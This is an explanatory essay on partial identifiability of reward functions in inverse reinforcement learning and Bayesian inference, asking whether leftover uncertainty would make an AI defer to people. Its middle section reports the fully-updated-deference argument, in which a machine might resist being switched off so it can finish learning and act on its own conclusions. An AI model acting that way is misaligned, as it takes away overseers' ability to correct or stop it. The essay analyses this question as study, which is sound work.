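# Partial identifiability of reward functions: how much uncertainty always remains, and whether it makes an AI defer

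## Learning what people want, and the hope that uncertainty will last

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from evidence such as the person's actions or stated preferences. The program outputs a reward function, a rule that gives each step of behaviour a number, and the usual assumption is that the person tries to maximise the discounted sum of those numbers. Designers use reward learning when they cannot write the rule themselves. They can write one for chess, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, contrasts chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a ready formula.

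Several reward functions can fit the same evidence equally well, and more evidence of the same kind does not always separate them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward function partially identifiable when this ambiguity remains even with infinite data. Reward functions that a given kind of data cannot separate form an equivalence class.

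Some AI safety researchers hope that a machine unsure of what people want will have a reason to let people overrule it. As the machine learns, it becomes less uncertain, which seems to weaken that reason. But if the ambiguity means that learning can never remove all of the uncertainty, perhaps the machine will always have some reason to defer.

### A drive home as a decision problem

Most of this work uses a formal model called a Markov decision process. For example, a driver going home reaches a junction and can take either the motorway or a country lane. The junction is a state, and so is each stretch of road beyond it. Taking the motorway and taking the lane are the actions available at the junction. The motorway is clear with probability 0.8 and jammed with probability 0.2. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on what happened earlier.

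Suppose arriving home is worth 10 to this driver, each step in a jam is worth −10, and every other step is worth 0. The driver gets home on the second step if the motorway is clear, and on the third if it is jammed or if they take the lane. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Here γ is 0.9.

A policy says what an agent does in each state, possibly with probabilities. The value V of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on, and the value Q of an action in a state is

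Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ runs over the possible next states and p is the probability of reaching each. Working backwards from home, the clear motorway has value 10. The jam has value −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, and the start of the lane has value 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the junction, then, the motorway is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1)) = 7.02 and the lane 0.9 × 9 = 8.10. An optimal policy takes the lane.

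### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the driver's behaviour to rewards that would explain it, usually with the transition probabilities and the discount factor already known. It has worked well for route choice. Rawat and Rust cite a study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh whose model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in data held back for testing. They also describe the largest published application they know of, in which Google researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Neither result shows that the inferred reward was the travellers' own, because a different reward that produces the same routes would have scored just as well.

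To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs a model of how a person with a given reward would act. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate name the three most common models as optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. They warn that the real relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these.

Modelling a person as optimal means assuming that they take only the best actions. This assumption fits ordinary inconsistency poorly. If the driver takes the lane on fifteen evenings out of twenty and the motorway on the other five, the assumption can hold only if the two routes are worth exactly the same to the driver.

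A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The driver above takes the lane on 75% of evenings when β = 1 and on 96% when β = 3. As β falls towards zero, the figure approaches 50%.

The entropy-maximising person values reward plus a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading choices out. The formula for their choice probabilities is the same as for a Boltzmann-rational person, but their Q-values also include the bonuses from later choices. A Boltzmann-rational person weighs each action as if every later choice will be perfect. The two models give the same probabilities at the junction because the roads beyond it offer no further choices.

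Economists have long used a model in which people always choose the best option, but their tastes shift randomly in ways an observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these shifts follow a suitable distribution, the model gives the same choice probabilities as entropy maximisation. A driver who likes variety and a driver with hidden moods can therefore leave identical records, and no amount of such data will distinguish them.

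Instead of watching a person act, a learner can ask which of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) the person prefers. This is called learning from pairwise comparisons. The usual model is again a softened form of rationality, in which the person prefers the first trajectory with probability σ(G₁ − G₂). Here G₁ and G₂ are the discounted sums of reward along the two trajectories, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) has a typical set-up, with independent pairs of trajectories of equal length, a yes-or-no label for each pair, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, also uses comparisons of this sort.

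### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one. In their four-state example, the observed policy keeps returning to state 1, where its chosen action leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in state 1 would explain this behaviour, but so would a high reward in state 2 or state 3, because state 1 is the way to reach them.

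The distribution before any data is the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner with no information, and one peaked at zero where most states probably do not matter. The likelihood of a reward function is the probability it gives to the observed behaviour, under the chosen model of the person. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the data:

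P(R | data) = P(data | R) × P(R) / P(data).

Three possible drivers show the rule at work. All of them value arriving home at 10 and are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

| Driver | Reward per step in a jam | Reward for the lane's view | Value of motorway | Value of lane | Evenings by the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates jams | −10 | 0 | 7.02 | 8.10 | 75% |
| Minds neither | 0 | 0 | 8.82 | 8.10 | 33% |
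| Loves the view | 0 | 2 | 8.82 | 9.90 | 75% |

A learner that considers only the top two rows and starts with even odds raises its probability of "hates jams" to about 70% after one evening by the lane. After twenty evenings, fifteen of them by the lane, the odds are roughly 1,800 to 1. The posterior is concentrating, with its probability gathering on an ever smaller set of reward functions.

The lane is worth 1.08 more than the motorway to the driver who loves the view, as it is to the one who hates jams, so both choose it equally often. Each possible choice on a given evening therefore has the same probability under both descriptions, and the odds between them stay at their prior value whether we observe twenty evenings or twenty million. This remaining uncertainty limits how concentrated our beliefs about the driver's reward can become.

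The minimum uncertainty that remains depends on the kind of data. Asked to compare a jammed trip with a trip by the lane, the driver who hates jams would pick the lane 99.99% of the time, and the one who loves the view would pick it about 86% of the time. A modest number of such questions would distinguish the two.

### A reward of zero everywhere

The simplest ambiguity predates the Bayesian treatment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. A policy is optimal if no other action beats the chosen one in any state, and when every reward is zero, every action is worth zero, so a driver with this reward would act optimally either by taking the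 lane or by circling the junction until the petrol ran out.

Amin and Singh (2016) write in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no single experiment can establish that an agent's reward is not constant. They add that an agent with a zero reward may do anything, including behave exactly like an agent that has a goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

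Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, from all the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two refinements, a limit on the size of the reward and a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. These rules give a usable answer, but the choice comes from the rules rather than the observed behaviour. Using Ng and Russell's method amounts to holding a prior belief about what rewards are like, because Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the policy is optimal and fully known, the method returns the most probable reward under a particular prior that peaks sharply at zero.

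The all-zero case can't support much, though, because it depends on the assumption that people are optimal. A Boltzmann-rational driver with no preferences would split evenings evenly between the two routes, so taking the lane on fifteen evenings out of twenty favours "hates jams" over "wants nothing" by about 14 to 1. A prior that gives little weight to people who want nothing would also make the all-zero reward unlikely. Neither step helps distinguish the driver who hates jams from the driver who loves the view, because both have ordinary, sensible tastes and drive home the same way.

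### The hope, and the three claims inside it

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the case for deference and the main objection to it through an exchange between two of the people involved. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which proposes that a machine should maximise a person's utility without being told what that utility is. The essay compares this to working for someone who has written down their wishes, sealed them in an envelope and locked it in a safe deposit box. The machine guesses that the person wished for paperclips and starts making them. If the person then shouts and lunges for the off switch, that is strong evidence that the machine guessed wrong, and a machine trying to fulfil the wishes in the envelope has reason to stop. Russell and his colleagues studied a small formal version of this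 situation, the off-switch game.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and act on its own conclusions. Russell replied that the machine would start from a weak prior and converge gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously along the way. He argued that it could become certain of something terrible only if its prior had ruled out the truth from the start. Yudkowsky answered that the machine will stop exploring, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects no further evidence that could settle its remaining doubts.

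A learner whose posterior has narrowed as far as its data allow fits that description, because it is still uncertain but has nothing more to learn from the data it receives. Partial identifiability restores the case for deference only if three separate things are true. Some uncertainty must always remain, it must affect what the machine should do, and deferring must help with it.

Suppose the driver buys a self-driving car that has learned from years of trips through the junction. As long as the car only watches, it will remain uncertain whether the driver hates jams or loves the view. Asking the driver to compare a few options would resolve this. Whether some uncertainty always remains therefore depends on all the evidence a machine could get, and on what it may assume about the person producing that evidence.

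The uncertainty that remains may not affect what the AI should do. On a normal evening both candidate rewards recommend the lane, so the car can take it without knowing why the driver likes it. As Skalse and colleagues point out, ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. Then one evening the lane is closed, the motorway is jammed, and the car can pay a toll worth 5 to leave the jam by a side road that takes just as long. Paying is worthwhile if the driver hates jams, since it removes a loss of 10, but if the driver loves the view, it loses 5 for no benefit. The candidates now recommend different actions, so the same ambiguity affects the decision.

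At the toll, the car seems to have good reason to defer, since the driver knows whether she minds jams. But her answer also removes the car's uncertainty, so next time the car no longer has that reason to ask. If she could not say, or if her answer left the two candidates as evenly matched as before, the uncertainty would last, but by the car's own estimate, letting her decide would gain nothing. For lasting uncertainty to keep the car deferring, it would have to remain after the car had learned everything it could, yet be resolved when the driver decides.

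## What a Bayesian learner believes when the data cannot separate the candidates

If a step in a jam has reward j, the lane's view has reward v, and arriving home still has reward 10, the lane's lead over the motorway is 0.9v − 0.18j − 0.72. A Boltzmann-rational driver's choices at the junction depend on j and v only through this lead. It equals 1.08 everywhere on the line v = 2 + 0.2j, so every driver on that line takes the lane on 75% of evenings. The line includes the driver who hates jams and the driver who loves the view, as well as a driver with j = −5 and v = 1 and one who enjoys jams, with j = 5 and v = 3.

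Two numbers, the lead and j, describe each of these rewards. The lead determines the equivalence class, and j determines the position within it. With enough evenings, we can estimate the lead as accurately as we like, but once we know the lead, more evenings give us no information about j. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) defines a parameter as non-identifiable if it is independent of the data given the other parameters, as j is here.

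The same split can be made for any reward and any kind of data. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, treat each equivalence class as a single value of a new parameter that the data can identify. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate call the division of rewards into such classes an invariance partition.

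### The factorised posterior

Write C for the class that contains a reward R. All rewards in a class give every possible data set the same probability, so P(data | R) = P(data | C). The prior probability of a reward is the prior probability of its class times its share of that class, or P(C) × P(R | C). Putting both into Bayes' rule gives

P(R | data) = [P(data | C) × P(C) / P(data)] × P(R | C) = P(C | data) × P(R | C).

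The data affect only P(C | data), the posterior on the class. The other factor, P(R | C), is the conditional prior, which stays the same however many observations the learner makes.

Suppose a learner considers four rewards, with A1 and A2 in one class and B1 and B2 in another. Their prior probabilities are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, respectively. Each observation is four times as likely under class A as under class B. The last column shows the learner's uncertainty as entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

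| Observations | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Class A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.182 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.727 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 0.229 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.914 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.749 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9985 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |

Five observations multiply the odds on class A by 4⁵, or 1,024, and nearly settle which class is right. A1 stays three times as probable as A2 throughout. The probability of A1 rises from 0.30 to about 0.75 because B1 and B2 are nearly ruled out, and more observations would not raise it past 0.75.

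A learner can therefore greatly change its beliefs about a reward that the data cannot identify. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that, for causal effects without identifiability, some uncertainty generally remains even with infinite data, but the posterior can still differ from the prior. So a rise in A1's probability does not show that the evidence favours A1 over A2. If A2 were the true reward, the observations would look the same, and the learner would still become 75% confident in A1.

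### What happens with unlimited data

The factorisation holds at every sample size. Statisticians and econometricians have worked out its consequences as the sample grows, mostly for problems that don't involve rewards. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that a Bayesian analysis is always possible if the prior on all the parameters is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one. But there is no "Bayesian free lunch", as Poirier puts it, because the data are uninformative about some quantities, whose prior and posterior distributions are identical.

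Moon and Schorfheide (2012) derived the limiting posterior in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*. They work with a "reduced-form" parameter, which the data can pin down and which corresponds to the class, and a "structural" parameter, which the data can only confine to a set, called the identified set. As data accumulate, the posterior on the structural parameter converges to its prior conditional on the true reduced-form value. The proof uses the fact that the learner's estimate of the reduced-form parameter converges to the true value. It also assumes that the conditional prior changes smoothly with that parameter, so averaging over the few values that remain plausible gives almost the same answer as using the true one.

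According to *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models*, as data accumulate, the posterior density falls to zero exponentially fast outside the identified region and stays above some positive constant inside it, provided the region has an interior. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) covers learners that have only a rough substitute for a likelihood, and problems that do not divide cleanly into a part the data reveal and a part they do not. In the simplest case, the limiting distribution is the prior restricted to the identified region and rescaled to total one.

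Reducing the posterior to one best estimate does not solve this problem. If a learner gives even odds to "hates jams" and "loves the view", its average jam reward is −5, but the driver's actual figure is either −10 or 0. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) proves the corresponding result for causal effects. If the prior gives weight to rival explanations that fit the data equally well but imply a different effect, the estimate converges to the wrong value unless their errors happen to cancel.

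### The floor on concentration

The spread that remains within the true class is the floor on concentration. For a numerical feature g of the reward, such as the driver's dislike of jams, the posterior variance splits into two parts:

Var(g | data) = E[Var(g | C) | data] + Var(E[g | C] | data).

The last term comes from uncertainty about which class is right, and it vanishes as the learner identifies the class. The variance then tends to Var(g | C = c), where c is the true class. Likewise, the posterior entropy tends to H(R | C = c), the entropy of the prior conditioned on that class. With odds of 3 to 1 between A1 and A2, this entropy is 0.81 bits. If the true reward had been in class B, whose members are equally probable, it would have been 1 bit.

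The variance is easy to work out for rounded data, a case Jiang bases on an example from Moon and Schorfheide. If a survey records people's ages in completed years, the average recorded age φ is between 0 and 1 year lower than the true average age θ, because the survey drops the months since each person's last birthday. A larger sample gives a better estimate of φ but doesn't help locate θ between φ and φ + 1.

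In the *Supplement to Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Moon and Schorfheide give the exact posterior for a simplified version, with normally distributed observations of variance 1, a flat prior on φ and a uniform prior on θ within its interval. For an interval of length 1 the density is

p(θ | data) = Φ(√n(θ − φ̂)) − Φ(√n(θ − φ̂ − 1)),

where n is the sample size, φ̂ is the sample average and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variance is 1/n + 1/12. The standard deviation is therefore 0.35 with 25 observations, 0.31 with 100 and 0.29 with 10,000, and no sample brings it below 1/√12, which is about 0.289. The difference θ − φ is one of Poirier's uninformed quantities: its distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 before the survey and after it.

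### The prior sets the height

A researcher who knows that birthdays fall evenly through the year can add half a year to the recorded average and remove the floor. The survey is the same, but the conditional prior has changed, and the researcher has good grounds for that change from outside the survey.

The same holds for the driver who takes the lane on 75% of evenings. If the learner considers only "hates jams" and "loves the view" and starts with even odds between them, the standard deviation of j never falls below 5. With prior odds of 9 to 1, it never falls below 3. A learner that starts with j uniform between −10 and 0 and v uniform between 0 and 2 ends with a standard deviation of 2.9 for j, the same as at the start. It has learned how the two tastes are related, v = 2 + 0.2j, but nothing about j on its own.

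A flat prior can still favour some candidates within the class, because a prior that is flat on one description of the problem is seldom flat on another. Suppose a camera trap photographs a fox on half of all nights. A photograph requires both that a fox comes, with probability p₁, and that the camera works, with probability p₂, so the data reveal only the product of the two. *On the Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable binomial model* (2026) gives the limiting density of p₂ under uniform priors on both probabilities as 1/(−p₂ ln α) between α and 1, where α is the long-run fraction of nights with a photograph. Here α = 0.5, so the density is twice as high at p₂ = 0.5 as at p₂ = 1. The learner therefore leans towards an unreliable camera, although the photographs provide no evidence for that view and the prior looked neutral.

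The learner also cannot spread its belief evenly over an unbounded class. The driver's line extends infinitely in both directions, so a uniform prior over it has an infinite total. *The Bayesian Way* cites a general result that such a model yields a proper posterior only if the conditional prior is proper. If the conditional prior is improper, more data will not make the posterior proper.

Economists face the same dependence when they study how interest rates or oil prices affect an economy, because their data usually determine a statistical summary of the economy but only narrow its causal structure to a set of possibilities. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers a central bank that uses Bayesian methods to choose a path for interest rates, and finds that its choice depends on the conditional prior no matter how long the historical record is. One check is to redo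 the analysis under every possible conditional prior and see how much the answers change. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies this check to the oil market. The estimated effects of a disruption to oil supply hardly change, but the prior matters more for the response of oil prices to changes in demand, which the data constrain less tightly. The same paper notes that in some earlier applications, much of the posterior's apparent information came from the conditional prior.

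The posterior alone does not show which part of its precision came from data. In the rounding example, a 90% credible interval (a range that holds 90% of the posterior probability) is about 0.9 years wide when the sample is large, while the identified set is a full year wide. The interval therefore excludes values of θ that the survey provides no evidence against. Moon and Schorfheide show that this happens generally in large samples, and recommend reporting the identified set and the conditional prior next to the credible interval. The same advice applies to rewards. If the prior had put A1 and A2 at 97 to 3, a 95% credible set would contain only A1, even though the data cannot separate the two.

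### Choosing one member by convention

Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning return a single reward and do not show the uncertainty that always remains. They add a rule, called a normalisation, that selects one reward from each class of rewards the data cannot separate. Kang describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points to a particularly simple one for an entropy-maximising person, which sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward is always in the same class as the person's true reward.

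For our driver, the rule gives a reward of −0.29 for taking the lane, −1.37 for taking the motorway and zero for everything else, including arriving home. These rewards reproduce her choices at the junction perfectly, but they are not a plausible account of what she wants.

In Bayesian terms, a normalisation is a conditional prior that puts all its probability on one member of the class. The variance and entropy within the class are then zero, so there is no floor on uncertainty, but the learner knows no more about the driver's tastes than one that treats every point on the line as possible. Florens and Simoni call identification of this kind "completely artificial" in parametric models. Whether partial identifiability keeps a machine unsure therefore depends on how the machine represents its beliefs, and a machine built around a normalised reward has no uncertainty within the class.

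### Uncertainty that is merely slow to go

Some uncertainty that more data would eventually remove still lasts for a very long time. Suppose one candidate driver takes the lane on 75% of evenings and another on 74%. They belong to different classes, so enough data will separate them. But each evening provides so little evidence on average that moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes about 11,400 evenings, or 31 years of driving home every day.

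After one year, a posterior split between these two looks much like a posterior split between "hates jams" and "loves the view". The learner can tell the cases apart without waiting for more data by computing what each candidate predicts. If the predictions differ at all, more data will eventually resolve the uncertainty, and the learner will lose any caution that depended on it.

### Beliefs about the set itself

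A learner can also ask which rewards remain possible without judging how probable each one is. Kline and Tamer (2016) observe that in many models a known rule determines the identified set from the reduced-form parameter, so a posterior on that parameter gives a posterior on the set. In the driver's case, the learner estimates how often she takes the lane, converts that frequency into a lead and draws the corresponding line. Observing more evenings makes the estimate of the line more precise, and the learner never needs a belief about where on the line the driver lies.

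*Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (Liao and Simoni, 2013) compares beliefs about the identified set with beliefs about the parameter itself. Its credible sets for the identified set require no prior on where the parameter lies within that set. The prior's influence on these credible sets fades as data accumulate, but its influence on beliefs about the parameter never disappears.

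The most general result of this kind is in Tamer and Walker (2026), *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*. They study people choosing among a finite number of options, and let the choice probabilities vary with circumstances in almost any smooth way. If the model is correct and the identified set varies continuously with the choice probabilities, the posterior probability that the inferred set lies more than any given distance from the true one goes to zero as the sample grows. The distance used is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of either set lies from the nearest point of the other. In simulations with 200 data sets at each sample size, the posterior gathered more closely around the true set as the samples grew.

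So a learner can become certain which set of reward functions fits the data without knowing which one in the set is correct. In *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, Gustafson asks how much a decision-maker gains from also having a probability distribution over the set. Without one, the learner cannot compute an expected reward and needs another rule for acting, such as guarding against the worst case in the set.

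### Confident error under the wrong likelihood

These results all assume that the learner's model of the person is right. Suppose the driver hates jams, but her satellite navigation routes her down the motorway by default and she often follows it without thinking. She takes the lane on seven of twenty evenings. A learner that attributes every choice to her tastes and considers only "hates jams" and "minds neither" moves from even odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of "minds neither". More evenings like these make it even more confident.

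Adding more candidates does not fix the problem. A learner that allows any j and v will settle on a line of rewards that make the motorway the better route, and it will remain uncertain about where on that line the driver's reward lies. Her actual reward is on a different line, to which the posterior gives almost no weight. The floor on the learner's uncertainty remains, but it measures how much candidates that are all wrong differ from each other.

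Tamer and Walker show that data can expose some errors of this kind. If no parameter value fits the true choice probabilities, the posterior probability that the identified set is empty tends to one, and the analyst can conclude that the model is wrong. This check would not detect the error in the driver's case. Many combinations of j and v make a Boltzmann-rational driver take the lane on 35% of evenings, so the set is not empty and the learner's model fits her behaviour exactly.

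## What demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined

With a correct model of the driver, the learner could identify the line of rewards that contains the driver's reward, but not which point on that line it is. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains for most kinds of evidence in common use, assuming that the learner's model of the person is exactly right. They describe an equivalence class by the changes to the reward that turn one member into another while leaving every possible observation as likely as before.

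*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses rewards of the form R(s, a, s′), which can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues only on the state and action. The paper notes that the wider definition reveals structure that the narrower ones miss.

### Potential shaping

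Potential shaping gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which must be zero wherever the task ends. It then changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In effect, shaping adds a state's potential to the person's reward when they enter the state and subtracts it when they leave. Over a whole trajectory these amounts cancel, except for the subtraction on leaving the first state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

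In a task with two states, X and Y, a person can stay or move to the other state at each step. Staying gives a reward of 1 in X and 2 in Y, and moving gives 0. With γ = 0.9, staying in Y forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. From X, moving at once and then staying in Y is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, while staying in X forever is worth 10. The table shows what happens if X has potential 10 and Y has potential 0.

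| Step | Original reward | Shaping adds | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 1 | −1 | 0 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| Move from X | 0 | −10 | −10 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| Stay in Y | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Move from Y | 0 | 9 | 9 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

Both action values in X fall by 10, and both in Y stay the same. Under either reward, moving is worth 0.8 more than staying in X, and staying is worth 3.8 more than moving in Y. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 therefore moves from X 69% of the time and stays in Y 98% of the time, whichever reward is the true one. Yet the two rewards seem to express very different preferences. Under the shaped reward, the single step with the highest reward is leaving Y, which this person rarely does.

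The reward consists of four numbers, but the behaviour determines only two quantities, the leads of 0.8 and 3.8. The remaining two degrees of freedom are the potentials of X and Y.

### Redistribution over successor states

An action with several possible outcomes allows a further change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. It moves reward from one outcome to another while keeping the action's average reward the same:

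E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a.

Suppose the driver feels a pleasure worth 1 whenever she finds the motorway clear and an annoyance worth 4 whenever she finds it jammed. These feelings average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so they have no effect on how often she takes the motorway. Redistribution also allows any reward for an impossible transition, because such transitions do not enter the average.

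Shaping and redistribution together can turn the reward of the driver who hates jams into that of the driver who loves the view. If the jam has a potential of −10, the start of the lane −2, the junction −1.8 and everything else 0, shaping cancels the dislike of the jam and adds a pleasure of 2 on the lane. It also makes turning onto a clear motorway at the junction worth 1.8 and turning onto a jammed one worth −7.2. These average to 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 7.2 = 0, so redistribution can remove them, which leaves exactly the reward of the driver who loves the view.

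A learner could rule out redistribution by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and action. Shaping would still be possible, with the average potential of the next state in place of Φ(s′). A stricter assumption is that rewards depend on the state alone. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, this fixes an entropy-maximising person's reward up to an additive constant exactly when no non-constant potential changes the reward of every action in a state by the same amount.

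The two-state task meets this condition. In X, the shaping term for staying contains the potential of X twice, and the term for moving contains the potentials of both X and Y, so the terms are equal only if the two potentials are. The drive home does not meet it. Both drivers have rewards that depend only on where they are, and at the junction a potential of −10 on a jam with probability 0.2 has the same expected value as a potential of −2 on the lane.

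### Scaling, and keeping only the best actions

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so R₂ = cR₁ with c > 0. It leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

An optimality-preserving transformation keeps only the set of best actions in each state. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the state for which

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

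with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the value of the state under the new reward. Actions that were optimal before must achieve that value, and all others must fall short of it by some amount, however large or small.

In the two-state task, we can set Ψ to zero everywhere. Moving from X and staying in Y then have reward 0, and the other two steps can have any negative rewards, such as −0.01 for staying in X and −1,000 for moving from Y. Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling are all special cases of this transformation.

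### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data in a single known environment. A fragment is any finite run of steps, including one with no steps. A whole trajectory begins in one of the task's starting states and never ends. A lottery is a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Where choices are noisy, the learner is assumed to know β.

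| Evidence | Changes to the reward that make no difference to it |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| An entropy-maximising policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable transitions |
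| Choices between lotteries | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus positive scaling |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least everything listed for lotteries |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and changes to impossible transitions, and in some tasks any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero rewards at zero |

The entry for optimal policies assumes that the person takes each optimal action at least some of the time. The learner can then infer that an action the person never takes is worse, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Without this assumption, the zero reward fits any behaviour.

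A learner also learns less from observing trips than from seeing the full policy. An optimal driver who always takes the lane never shows what she would do in a traffic jam, so the rewards on the motorway could be almost anything that does not make it worth taking. Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising people try every action eventually, so watching their trips instead of seeing their full policy adds uncertainty only about the rewards of transitions that nobody can reach.

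Comparisons of whole trips are sensitive to redistribution, so they can distinguish the two drivers. A jammed trip is worth 9 less than a trip by the lane for the driver who hates jams, and 1.8 less for the driver who loves the view. Shaping alone would have raised or lowered the value of both trips by the same amount, because both start at the junction.

Shaping also affects comparisons of fragments. A person with the original two-state reward would choose one step of staying in Y over one step of moving from Y 88% of the time, while a person with the shaped reward would do so about 0.1% of the time.

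### Why a noisy policy leaves exactly this much open

The proof for Boltzmann-rational people first shows that neither transformation affects behaviour. Redistribution leaves Q unchanged, because Q depends only on average rewards. Shaping lowers Q by Φ(s) for every action in state s, as in the two-state table. The probability of action a in state s, π(a | s), is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so shaping multiplies these terms for every action in the state by the same factor, exp(−βΦ(s)), and the probabilities don't change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* makes the same point for entropy-maximising people, whose policy depends only on the differences between action values.

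Next, the proof shows that no other change goes unnoticed. The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. The best action a* is also the one the person takes most often, so

A(s, a) = (1/β) ln[π(a | s) / π(a* | s)].

In X, for example, the person stays 31% of the time and moves 69%, and ln(0.31/0.69) = −0.8. A learner who knows the policy and β therefore knows every advantage.

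Now suppose R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy, and so the same advantages. Shape R₁ with the potential Φ(s) = V₁(s) − V₂(s). The shaped reward has the same state values as R₂ and the same advantages, hence the same Q. But Q determines the average reward of each action, since

E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[V(S′)].

The shaped reward and R₂ therefore agree on the average reward of every action in every state, so they differ only by redistribution. The argument for entropy-maximising people is nearly the same, but uses their own version of Q.

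Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states, but later work reaches the same conclusion without that assumption. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, allow a continuum of states and write out every reward that fits an entropy-maximising policy:

R(s, a) = f(s) + (1/β) ln π(a | s) − γE[f(S′)],

where f can be almost any function of the state. If f is zero, this is the logarithmic reward that made arriving home worth nothing to the driver. Belomestny and colleagues choose f by a least-squares rule, and they are careful to describe this as picking one representative of the class.

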